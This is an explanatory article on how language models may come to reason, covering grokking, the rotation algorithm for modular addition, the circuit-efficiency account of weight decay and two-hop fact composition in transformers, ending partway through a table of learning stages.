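# Do language models learn to reason by gradually replacing memorised patterns with reusable circuits?

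## What is being claimed, and what are the rival answers?

A language model is a neural network that estimates what text is likely to come next. Training improves its predictions by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, without developers writing in any rules of grammar, arithmetic or logic. Models trained this way also learn to reason, in the everyday sense of drawing conclusions that the given facts do not state outright. Researchers disagree about how that happens. One answer is that a model first stores patterns from its training text, then slowly replaces them with many small, reusable pieces of computation.

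There is now little doubt that language models can reason. AI systems, alone or with mathematicians, have solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers.

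A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written, so memorisation in the narrow sense does not explain a result like this one. But the result doesn't show that the model contains a general reasoning procedure, because a model could also produce new things by combining a huge number of narrow rules in ways that don't appear in its training text. The open question is how training builds this ability.

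### What happens in pretraining

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of their training. Software splits a large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and zero for a probability of 1.

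In each training step, the software averages the loss over a batch of text, works out which direction to move each weight to lower that average, and moves it slightly in that direction. A full-scale run repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the run. Without these copies there would be little evidence on this question, because researchers need early ones to see what the model could do at that point and which of its parts were responsible.

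A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn adds to that list. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, the list after a layer equals the list before it plus the outputs of the layer's attention heads and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

An attention head moves information between positions. It compares the current token with the earlier ones, turns the match scores into shares that add up to one, and combines information from those positions in those proportions. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's list of numbers by a matrix of weights to get a much longer list, applies a simple function to each entry (the original transformer set negative entries to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it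 to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, whose value is high when the input matches some pattern or, quite often, any of several unrelated patterns. Heads mostly route and combine information, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve stored facts.

Reuse is possible because every part of the model reads from the same running list and adds to it, so each part's output is available to all later parts. For example, a head that finds repeated phrases can supply them to any later computation that needs them.

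### Memorisation, generalisation, circuits and skills

A network memorises when it gets a training example right by storing something specific to that example, so the success does not carry over to new cases. It generalises when it also gets right cases that were not in the training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic with remainders, where numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, as hours do on a clock. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 follows 4. On the rule x³ + xy² + y, the networks memorised the entries they trained on but failed to work out the rest within the training budget, even when they trained on 95% of the table. On division, a network that trained on half of the table generalised, eventually filling in nearly all of the other half correctly.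 Testing only the training entries would not have revealed this difference, because the networks learned those entries in both cases.

Memorisation may well come in degrees. In the discussion under Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda guessed that a network fits a rough curve to all its examples rather than storing them one by one, and that more capacity improves the fit a bit everywhere. He had not tested this.

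A circuit is a small set of a network's components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which needs two attention heads. Suppose the surname Dursley has appeared earlier in a text as the tokens D, urs and ley, and D has just appeared again. One head has already marked each position with the token that came before it. The other head attends to the position marked D, which holds urs, and raises the probability of urs as the next token.

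A micro-skill is a narrow ability that many larger tasks use. For example, carrying a digit is used in adding up a bill and in working out a date or a distance. A circuit is the mechanism a model uses to perform a skill. Skills and circuits need not match one to one, since a network can have several circuits for the same skill.

A phase change is a change in ability or internal structure that happens over a short stretch of training compared with the periods before and after it. For example, in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and the models' ability to use earlier text improved sharply over the same period.

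Researchers use the term "phase change" in different ways. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) applies the near-synonym "phase transition" to any abrupt change in a behaviour or a metric. Nanda and Lieberum require a plateau or slow improvement, followed by rapid improvement that then levels off. Barez and colleagues use the term for qualitative shifts, which need not be discontinuous. Researchers can therefore agree about the shape of a curve but disagree about whether it shows a phase change.

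### Three claims in one

The statement that reusable circuits gradually replace memorised patterns contains three claims, and any of them can be true without the others.

One claim is that reasoning consists of many small circuits that different tasks share. It would be false if models reasoned mostly through a single general procedure, or if each task had its own circuits. Sharing is the hardest part to show, because finding a circuit behind one task doesn't establish that other tasks use it. A researcher also has to show that the same components do the same job in a different task, for instance by switching them off (ablation) and checking which other tasks are affected.

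Another claim is that memorised patterns come first and are later displaced, which could mean three things. The weights might stop storing the memorised material. They might keep storing it while the model's answers stop depending on it. Or the model might keep using all of it while circuits account for a growing share of everything else the model learns, which is hardly displacement. Even in a small network, how the change happens is debatable. Nanda and Lieberum describe regularities that reduce how much the network has to memorise. For example, a network that learns x + y = y + x needs to remember only half of an addition table. A reader replied with a different account, in which the network keeps its memorised answers and guesses when it doesn't have one. The guesses improve unnoticed until they are good enough to make the memorised answers redundant.

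The last claim is about pace, that the displacement is gradual.

Some findings fit one part of the claim but not the others. In the small network that Nanda and Lieberum analysed, an algorithm for a single task replaced a memorised table, so there was displacement without a collection of shared circuits. Fu (2024) hypothesises that circuits for memorisation and circuits for reasoning coexist in the same model, but says that concrete evidence is lacking. If they do coexist, the composition claim could hold without any displacement. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that a language model's internal representation of numbers developed smoothly from the start of pretraining. That change was gradual, but it did not replace a memorised stage.

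### Gradual on which axis, and at which level?

The pace claim has a further problem. The same training run can look sudden or slow depending on how one draws the graph.

The division network of Power and colleagues got its training examples almost perfectly right in under 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising until 100,000 steps and took close to 1,000,000 to become almost perfect on entries it had not seen. This long delay is called "grokking". The published graph has a logarithmic axis, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same width, so the climb from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps fills one sixth of the picture and looks sudden. On a linear axis, the same interval fills nine tenths of the picture. A reader who saw only one of the two graphs would get a wrong or incomplete idea of how suddenly the network generalised.

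How gradual learning looks also depends on whether it is plotted against training steps or the amount of data. In full-scale pretraining, most of the text is new at each step, so the two rise together. The small experiments reuse the same data. The network that Nanda and Lieberum analysed saw the same 3,800 or so examples at every one of 40,000 steps, so a plot against distinct examples seen would put its entire history at a single point. Researchers can also vary how much data a network gets. For one of their harder tables, Power and colleagues found that when the network had between 25% and 30% of the entries, removing a further 1% lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. At that rate, five such cuts multiply the time by between five and eight. Experiments that stop after a fixed number of steps will therefore show a sharp threshold in the amount of data needed to generalise,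 even if no single run contains a sharp change.

Model size is a different kind of axis, because each point on it is a separate network. Claims about emergent abilities, which seem absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, usually rest on graphs like this, often with computing power on a logarithmic axis. Such a graph may show that a large model can do something a small one can't, but it doesn't show how either model learned.

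Whether learning looks gradual or sudden can also depend on the level at which it is measured. Nanda and Lieberum trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers and split its loss into six parts, one for each digit of the answer. Each part dropped suddenly at a different time, in an order that varied from run to run. Over the same training steps, the average of the six parts fell more or less steadily, with some bumps. With fifteen-digit numbers there were sixteen drops.

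Conversely, steady improvement on the parts of a task can also produce sudden improvement on the whole. Suppose a model improves steadily at every digit of a six-digit sum, is equally accurate on each digit, and makes independent errors. Its chance of getting the whole sum right is then its chance of getting one digit right, raised to the sixth power.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Loss on that digit | Chance of getting all six right |
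|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 12% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 53% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 94% |

If we grade only complete sums, near-total failure turns into near-total success, mostly in the later part of the improvement. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete in training, whose jumps get higher gradually while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. The same post points out that real tasks often have such a threshold. A long chain of reasoning can fail at any step, so the sharp curve is the one that matters to a user.

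Training changes the weights in small steps, so nearly everything is gradual at that level. The post gives the example of a network learning parity (whether a count is odd or even), where the error fell abruptly while the weights on the relevant inputs grew steadily. Barez and colleagues describe something similar with induction. They report that in controlled settings many heads developed the behaviour gradually, and the sharp change came from their sum.

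If "gradual" only means that weights change smoothly, the claim is true but almost uninformative. If it means that average loss falls smoothly, the claim is true of most large runs and compatible with every rival answer. The version worth testing is that the model's correct answers come to depend less on stored examples and more on shared circuit components over a long part of the run, measured on a linear scale of training steps.

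### The rival answers

One rival answer is that models become able to reason in general after a single sudden change. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to supporting this. It reports that transformers can learn to combine stored facts without writing out the steps, but only through grokking, in which training continues far beyond the point where the model fits its training examples. Some forum writers go further and treat reasoning correctly in a domain as the same thing as having grokked it. The paper's results are narrower. It studied two types of reasoning, comparison and composition, and on composition the models failed to generalise systematically to examples unlike those in training, which they should have managed if they had learned to reason in general.

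Nanda warns against reading grokking this way. In a later review of his own post, he calls it a fragile state that appears when the settings are just right and the network sees the same data again and again. He thinks real reasoning may well consist of many circuits that each form suddenly, in which case no model would grok it all at once. This is the answer that many small jumps average out to a smooth curve. Nanda had already proposed it as speculation in the 2022 post, citing the addition experiment as part of his evidence, and Michaud and colleagues developed it into a theory of quanta, pieces of knowledge that a model has either fully learned or not learned at all. It shares the composition claim with the gradual-replacement answer and differs only on how quickly each circuit forms. Nanda cautions that the idea needs much more evidence from real models.

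Others doubt that training replaces anything. In essays on AI forums, they argue that networks are bags of heuristics, simple rules that each cover part of a task, and that training adds more rules and better ways of combining them. The usual example is arithmetic, where some neurons respond when the answer lies between, say, 150 and 180. A related essay describes a language model as an enormous lookup table whose entries are shallow circuits instead of fixed answers, which the model can chain together. On these views, training has neither an early stage of pure storage nor a later stage of proper algorithms. However, a large enough set of heuristics can imitate any computation, and one essayist concedes that this makes some versions of the idea unfalsifiable. Simple rules are also easier for researchers to find than complicated structures, which biases the evidence towards them. The view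 becomes testable when it predicts something definite, such as that a model will still rely on its early heuristics late in training.

The remaining answer is that models improve smoothly, with no discrete mechanisms. Its usual support is work that Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo presented at NeurIPS 2023, which argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. Miranda discusses it in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024). But that argument is about test scores, which can improve smoothly however many circuits a model contains. The number representations in *Convergent Evolution* don't settle the question either, because they formed smoothly but have a definite structure. Researchers have found circuits in trained models and disabled them with predictable results, so the extreme form of this answer looks wrong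 for at least some skills. A weaker form, in which mechanisms exist but grow without jumps, is much harder to dismiss and is very close to the gradual-replacement answer.

The answer may differ between skills. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) followed several features through a single training run. Features that depend on a single word, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, emerged abruptly, while syntax and performance on a test that required combining several words emerged gradually. The paper hypothesises that a model can learn a word-level cue all at once but has to build up relations between tokens. The models in *In-Context Algebra* (2025) learned to copy facts during a sharp drop in the loss, then more slowly developed abilities that seem to build on copying. Chance also plays a part. *Convergent Evolution* trained transformers on three-digit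 addition, changing only the random starting point, and one run jumped to generalisation while another did no better than guessing.

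## How does a small network replace a memorised table with an algorithm?

The best-understood case of an algorithm replacing stored answers is a small transformer that adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours. Power and colleagues, who discovered grokking on tasks like this one, noticed that a network trained on such sums had arranged the numbers in a circle in its output weights, but they did not work out how it used the circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked this out in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, building on the analysis that Nanda and Lieberum had posted the year before.

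The network reads three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of a and b and tested it on the rest. Each training step used every training pair, so a step is also an epoch, one full pass through the training data. The network soon got all its training pairs right, but it did badly on the test pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them climbed to nearly 100%.

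### Addition by rotation

The network adds by turning around a circle. If the numbers 0 to 112 sit at equal distances around a clock face, turning by a and then by b ends at the right answer, and going past the top takes care of the remainder. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which give the horizontal and vertical position of a point on the circle. The calculation has four steps:

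1. The embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, and it sets how many marks around the circle each unit moves the point.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. They approximate two standard identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
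3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights calculate cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This is 1 when c is right, because the remaining angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. For every other c it is lower.
4. The network adds up these cosines over several frequencies. The total is the candidate's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

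A clock with seven hours is small enough to check by hand. On this clock, 4 + 5 is 2, because 9 − 7 = 2. With k = 1, each unit is 51.4 degrees. The number 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43, and the number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The first identity gives the cosine of the sum, (−0.90 × −0.22) − (−0.43 × −0.97) = −0.22, and the second gives its sine, (−0.43 × −0.22) + (−0.90 × −0.97) = 0.97. These values correspond to 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2 on the clock. The table shows the score of each candidate answer for k = 1, for k = 2, and for both together.

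| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency raises the right answer's lead over the runners-up from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding frequencies matters more on the larger clock, where any single frequency puts the right answer ahead by only about 0.0015. Different frequencies have different runners-up, so adding a few widens the lead. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, and the sets differed.

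Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the other components of the logits were slightly harmful. When they deleted the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

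### How the algorithm forms

Once they knew the five frequencies, the researchers could look for them at earlier points in training. They defined two measures.

Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies and a constant remain in the logits. It is low if the algorithm works, even when memorised answers dominate the full logits.

Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the researchers remove only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over all frequencies, so this removal should barely affect them. If excluded loss is high, the network is using the algorithm to get its training pairs right.

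| Period | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High and flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls suddenly |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary training and test curves stayed flat while the network relied less and less on memorisation for its correct training answers. Test accuracy lagged because memorisation still added noise on unseen pairs. With that noise deleted, the network could already generalise. During cleanup, training removed the noise from the weights, and the test loss dropped. The periods overlap because the algorithm kept improving during cleanup.

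This is displacement in the strongest sense set out earlier, because the weights largely stop storing the memorised material. The change was gradual inside the network but much more abrupt in the test results. Even the abrupt part, cleanup, took 4,600 of the 14,000 epochs, or about a third.

Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive measures like these from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The two measures could therefore miss a temporary mechanism that used other frequencies and later vanished. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the measures also do not predict when the test score will jump.

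*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) suggests that networks already contain part of the algorithm while they are still memorising. Swaroop trained networks with a single hidden layer and no attention to add modulo 97. Their input weights followed square waves, which flip between two levels, instead of smooth sines, but the waves' offsets still added up in the way that adding angles requires. Networks trained on data in which 30% of the selected labels were wrong scored 0.40% on new pairs. Replacing each neuron's weights with perfect waves of the same frequency and offset raised the score to 95.8%. The same replacement also recovered substantial accuracy from checkpoints saved when networks had only just fitted their training data.

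So the weights seem to contain much of the algorithm before the network can use it. The repair supplies part of the answer, because someone who already knows the algorithm decides what a perfect wave looks like. But Swaroop also tried the repair on random weights and concluded that it does not explain the result on its own.

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) measured the same lag without assuming what the finished algorithm would be. At points during training, the researchers fitted a new output layer to the network's internal features, using only the training pairs, and tested it separately, leaving the network unchanged. In all 20 runs on addition modulo 31, the new layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did. Throughout the 7,500 updates they studied, training accuracy was perfect and training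 loss varied by less than 8%. They used an unusual update rule whose steps stay the same length however small the gradient is, so the size of the lag may not carry over to ordinary training. As in the transformer, though, useful features formed before the network produced answers that depended on them.

It is less clear how far different networks converge on one algorithm. Swaroop's square waves differ from the transformer's sines, but *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) cites McCracken and colleagues, who argue that both types of network carry out the same abstract procedure.

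### Why the algorithm wins

A network that gets every training example right still has a loss above zero, because the loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. The network can lower its loss further through larger logits, which make its right answers more confident. The simplest way to get larger logits is to have larger weights.

Weight decay pushes the other way. It is a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In effect, training then minimises

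prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the decay. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this turns training into a competition between circuits. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If the memorising circuit and the generalising circuit both get the training pairs right, training can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

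On this account, grokking requires three conditions: the network has both a circuit that generalises and one that only memorises, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it is learned more slowly. A simulation with two fixed lookup tables whose strengths could vary showed grokking when all three conditions held. The test loss never fell when the generalising table was less efficient, and it fell without delay when both tables were equally quick to learn.

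The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorising circuit has to store more for each new example, so it needs larger weights to stay equally confident. An addition algorithm handles new examples without changing. There should therefore be a critical amount of data below which memorisation is more efficient and above which the algorithm is.

Varma and colleagues tested this on the same addition task. They trained some networks on random labels, so that those networks could only memorise. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that used the algorithm did not.

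They also predicted that grokking could run backwards. To test this, they took networks that had learned the full table perfectly and continued training them on a small part of it. Below a certain amount of data, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to near zero, although the networks had previously answered them correctly. The threshold was sharp, and it stayed in the same place when they changed the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. These networks therefore keep the algorithm only while there is enough training data that memorising it would require larger weights.

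Under the theory, a network near the threshold could end up with only the memorised table, only the algorithm, or a lasting mixture of both. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical amount. At least six ended with clearly partial generalisation, and one shown in detail reached 83%. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

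That slowness can make a network look as if it will never grok. Nanda and colleagues found that their network generalised after a delay when trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs, and immediately when trained on 60% or more. With 20%, it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. But 20% is about 2,550 pairs, which is more than Varma and colleagues used in any of those 200 runs. If their theory is right, Nanda's network probably just needed more training.

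### Is weight decay necessary?

Weight decay can't be the whole cause of grokking, because Power and colleagues trained the division network in the best-known graph of grokking without it. But it clearly helps. In their other experiments, adding weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other changes they tried.

Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking slows down with less weight decay but doesn't always disappear. In their own transformer, Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or a substitute for it. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, worked as a substitute, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

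Several recent papers challenge the role of weight decay more directly. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weights kept growing. The paper concludes that grokking does not require shrinking weights, which seems right. Its claim that this is also evidence against the efficiency account is less convincing, because efficiency means the size of the logits relative to the weights, and that ratio can improve while both grow.

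*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) also reports generalisation without weight decay, and gives weight decay only a supporting role. But that experiment used 80% of the pairs for training. Networks with that much data usually generalise without a long delay, which is the reason *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) gives for training on only 20%. The result therefore does little to explain why a network that has already memorised its data would start to generalise.

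Other work supports a large role for weight decay, at least when it is used. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that, once a network has memorised its data, training approximately minimises the size of the weights while keeping the training loss at zero. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) summarises 2026 experiments in which Manir and Rupa found that grokking depends mainly on regularisation (weight decay and similar pressures) and the training method, and less on the type of network.

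It is also unclear whether a network needs weight decay to keep an algorithm it has already learned. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), removing weight decay from a network that had grokked a bracket-matching task lowered its accuracy by only 0.009. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), networks trained without weight decay generalised but lost the ability after about ten million steps on the same data. The efficiency account doesn't predict that collapse, because it assumes weight decay. Weight decay looks like the best understood of several pressures that can favour an algorithm over a table.

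### Hidden progress without memorisation

A network can improve invisibly even when it has nothing to memorise. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed this with sparse parity, a harder version of the earlier odd-or-even task. Each input is a random string of bits, and the answer depends on whether a few particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The network has to discover which bits count. If three of 50 bits count, there are 19,600 possible sets. Finding two of the three is no better than finding none, because the network's answers are still no more accurate than guesses.

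The networks saw new examples at every training step. Most types of network stayed near chance for a long time and then improved very quickly. Training does not seem to search at random for the right bits, because a random search would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million trials did. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's random starting weights, and much less on the examples it saw.

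Training steadily strengthens the weights on the input bits that determine the answer. Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network that shows why this produces a sudden improvement. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If there are three relevant bits and their weights all equal w, each weight grows at a rate of w². Starting from 1, a weight takes 0.9 units of time to reach 10, and only another 0.09 to reach 100. Meanwhile, the irrelevant bits add noise, which hides the signal until the relevant weights are large. So for most of the run, the network makes progress that its score doesn't reflect. Barak and colleagues proved that, as the number of bits grows, this network spends almost all its training time with an error rate of at least 49%.

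The modular addition network also improved internally before its test score rose, but its algorithm had to replace memorised answers. Networks trained on sparse parity with new data have no memorised answers to replace, so a sudden rise in test accuracy is not evidence that memorisation has given way to something else. When Barak and colleagues limited the number of examples, the networks also showed grokking, fitting those examples first and generalising later. Michaud and colleagues later used a version with many parities at once to develop their theory of quanta.

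### How far does this carry over?

Grokking in the narrow sense, where a network generalises long after it fits its training data, depends on repeated data. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on five-digit addition and two other tasks, continuing repeated sequences and picking out an unusual token. With new data at every step, the loss still dropped sharply, but training and test loss fell together, so there was no grokking. When they limited the training data to 700 examples for addition and 512 for each of the other tasks, grokking appeared in all three.

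That gap also depends on the settings. Power and colleagues' networks generalised only when the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, stayed within a factor of about ten. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. Barez and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the starting weights. There is also no natural minimum length for the delay. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) requires at least 500 epochs between perfect training accuracy and 95% test accuracy.

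Long training does not guarantee grokking. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained four transformers on sums and differences of single digits, leaving out the four expressions that combine 5 and 7. They then tested each model ten times on each of those expressions. The smallest model, with about 1,460 parameters (adjustable numbers), got all 40 attempts right, while the three larger models got none right. Barron and White then trained the largest, with 10.63 million parameters, for 1.5 million iterations to see whether it would grok, but it still scored 0 out of 40.

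They conclude that a large model may get stuck in memorisation, but the long run is weak evidence for this. It was a single run, with a tenth of the weight decay and at most a thousandth of the learning rate that Nanda and colleagues used. Grokking is so sensitive to these settings that the model may have failed for reasons unrelated to its size. The two middle-sized models are stronger evidence, because they failed with the same learning rate that worked for the smallest.

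Even so, the smallest model had not learned addition in general. On problems with numbers up to 19, it got 0% of additions and 4.75% of subtractions right. The experiment therefore compares a model that filled small gaps in its memorised table with models that did not, and none of them had a general algorithm. The broader claim that more capacity pushes models towards memorisation is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning abilities of much larger models.

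The standard definition of grokking doesn't fit pretraining, where little of the text repeats, so *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) and *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) both adapt it to look for a similar effect. The experiments on combining stored facts are closer to reasoning, but they also depend on grokking.

The efficiency argument might apply more widely than grokking does, because developers also train large models with weight decay and on far more text than the models could store. But Varma and colleagues note that the sharp change in their network depends on a gap between circuits that are quick to learn but inefficient and circuits that are slow to learn but efficient. They expect a language model to have many families of circuits, with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. If so, the same competition could produce many partial replacements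 at different times, without one visible switch from memory to algorithm.

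## Does reasoning over several facts arise in the same way?

An addition network needs no facts about the world, but much everyday reasoning combines several such facts. The simplest case is a two-hop question, such as "Who is the boss of Ann's neighbour?" If Ann's neighbour is Ben and Ben's boss is Carla, the answer is Carla. Researchers call Ben the bridge entity because he connects the two facts.

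A chatbot asked for the boss of Ann's neighbour can write down that the neighbour is Ben, then look up Ben's boss. Most of the experiments below prevent this by making the model answer immediately. The model could have memorised the answer, but that wouldn't help it name the boss of Ann's doctor. To answer new questions, it needs a circuit that looks up the first fact and uses the result to look up the second.

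Such a circuit only works if the model stores the second fact in layers after those that look up the first, because information moves through a transformer's layers in one direction. If only the early layers store the fact that Carla is Ben's boss, the model has already passed them by the time it has identified Ben.

### Two lookups in a row

In *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2024, final version), Wang, Yue and colleagues trained networks from scratch on invented facts. They made up 2,000 entities and gave each 20 relations to other entities, for a total of 40,000 facts. Each entity and each type of relation was a single arbitrary token.

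The training data for an eight-layer transformer contained all 40,000 facts and a random selection of two-hop questions with their answers. These questions used only 95% of the facts. The other 5%, called the isolated facts, appeared in training individually but never in a question. One test used new questions that combined facts from the 95%, and a harder test used questions that combined two isolated facts.

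With 7.2 two-hop questions for each combinable fact, the network got over 99% of its training data right after about 14,000 steps. By then it had scored no higher than 9.2% on the first test, but that score kept rising and was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. It still scored zero on the harder test after two million steps.

Generalisation came sooner when training included more two-hop questions per fact. The efficiency argument from the addition networks explains why. A network that memorises has to store every fact and every two-hop answer. A network with two lookups has to store at most 80,000 items, one copy of each fact for the early layers and one for the later layers. The experiment's design implies these approximate figures:

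| Two-hop questions per combinable fact | Two-hop questions in training | Share of all possible questions about these facts | Items to store by memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 19% | 176,800 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% | 313,600 |
| 18 | 684,000 | 95% | 724,000 |

At the highest ratio, the network reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was hardly any delay. But it had trained on nearly every possible question, and the test covered only the few that were left out.

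Wang and colleagues also varied the number of entities from 2,000 to 10,000 while keeping the ratio fixed. The delay, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same. They present this as a correction to the idea of a critical amount of data, which Varma and colleagues had tested on addition. The two results conflict less than this suggests, because extra addition examples increase only what the memorising circuit has to store, whereas extra entities bring new facts that both circuits have to store and so don't favour either one.

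### What changed inside the network

The researchers used two methods to see how the network reached its answers. The logit lens applies the output weights to the numbers in a middle layer, which shows what the network would predict if it stopped there. For causal tracing, they ran the network on two questions that differed in one token, copied the numbers at one layer and position from one run into the other, and counted how often the answer changed.

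After grokking, the network used two lookups. By layer 5, it had looked up the bridge entity (Ben, in the example) and held it at the position of the first relation, "neighbour". It held the second relation, "boss", at a separate position. The layers above combined the two to look up the answer.

When the network had just fitted its training data, the logit lens already showed the bridge entity at layer 5, but replacing it barely changed the answer. The network was probably going straight from the whole question to a memorised answer. With further training, the bridge entity's influence on the answer grew. So the network learned the first lookup early and took longer to learn the second.

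This is weaker evidence of displacement than the addition network provides. Wang and colleagues traced questions from the training set, so they showed that answers the network had once memorised came to depend on the two lookups, but not that the weights had lost the memorised answers. They also found that stronger weight decay sped up generalisation, which fits the efficiency account.

The circuit makes only the memorised answers to two-hop questions redundant. The network must still memorise the facts themselves, because it can't work them out from anything else in the data, and the circuit needs a second copy of many of them.

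### Why comparison carried over to isolated facts

Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare two entities, for example to answer which of two people is younger. The data covered 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and 10% of the facts were isolated. The networks again generalised well only after long training, but this time they also succeeded on isolated facts.

The reason seems to be in which layers the network needs the facts. It can look up both ages at once in the early layers and compare them in the later ones, so one copy of each fact is enough, and the isolated facts are stored in the same place as the rest. A two-hop question needs its second fact in the later layers, but training on a fact by itself doesn't require a copy there.

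If this explanation is right, letting the later layers use the same weights as the early ones should solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found that it did, although the network succeeded on isolated facts much later than on the others. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more fully by running the same four layers several times. With one run, the network failed completely on isolated facts. With two runs it learned to combine them in about 7,000 epochs, and with four runs in about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, never succeeded, so the extra computation was not enough without access to the stored facts.

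### Three stages, and what each one needs

The harder test in Wang and colleagues' experiment used isolated facts for both hops, so a score of zero did not show which hop had failed. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the hops separately, using the same numbers of entities and facts. They found three stages:

| Stage | What the network can newly do | What this depends on |
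|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Answer its training questions | Repeated training on them |
| Generalisation to familiar facts | Answer new questions about facts that training had combined | Having seen the particular second fact used as a second hop |
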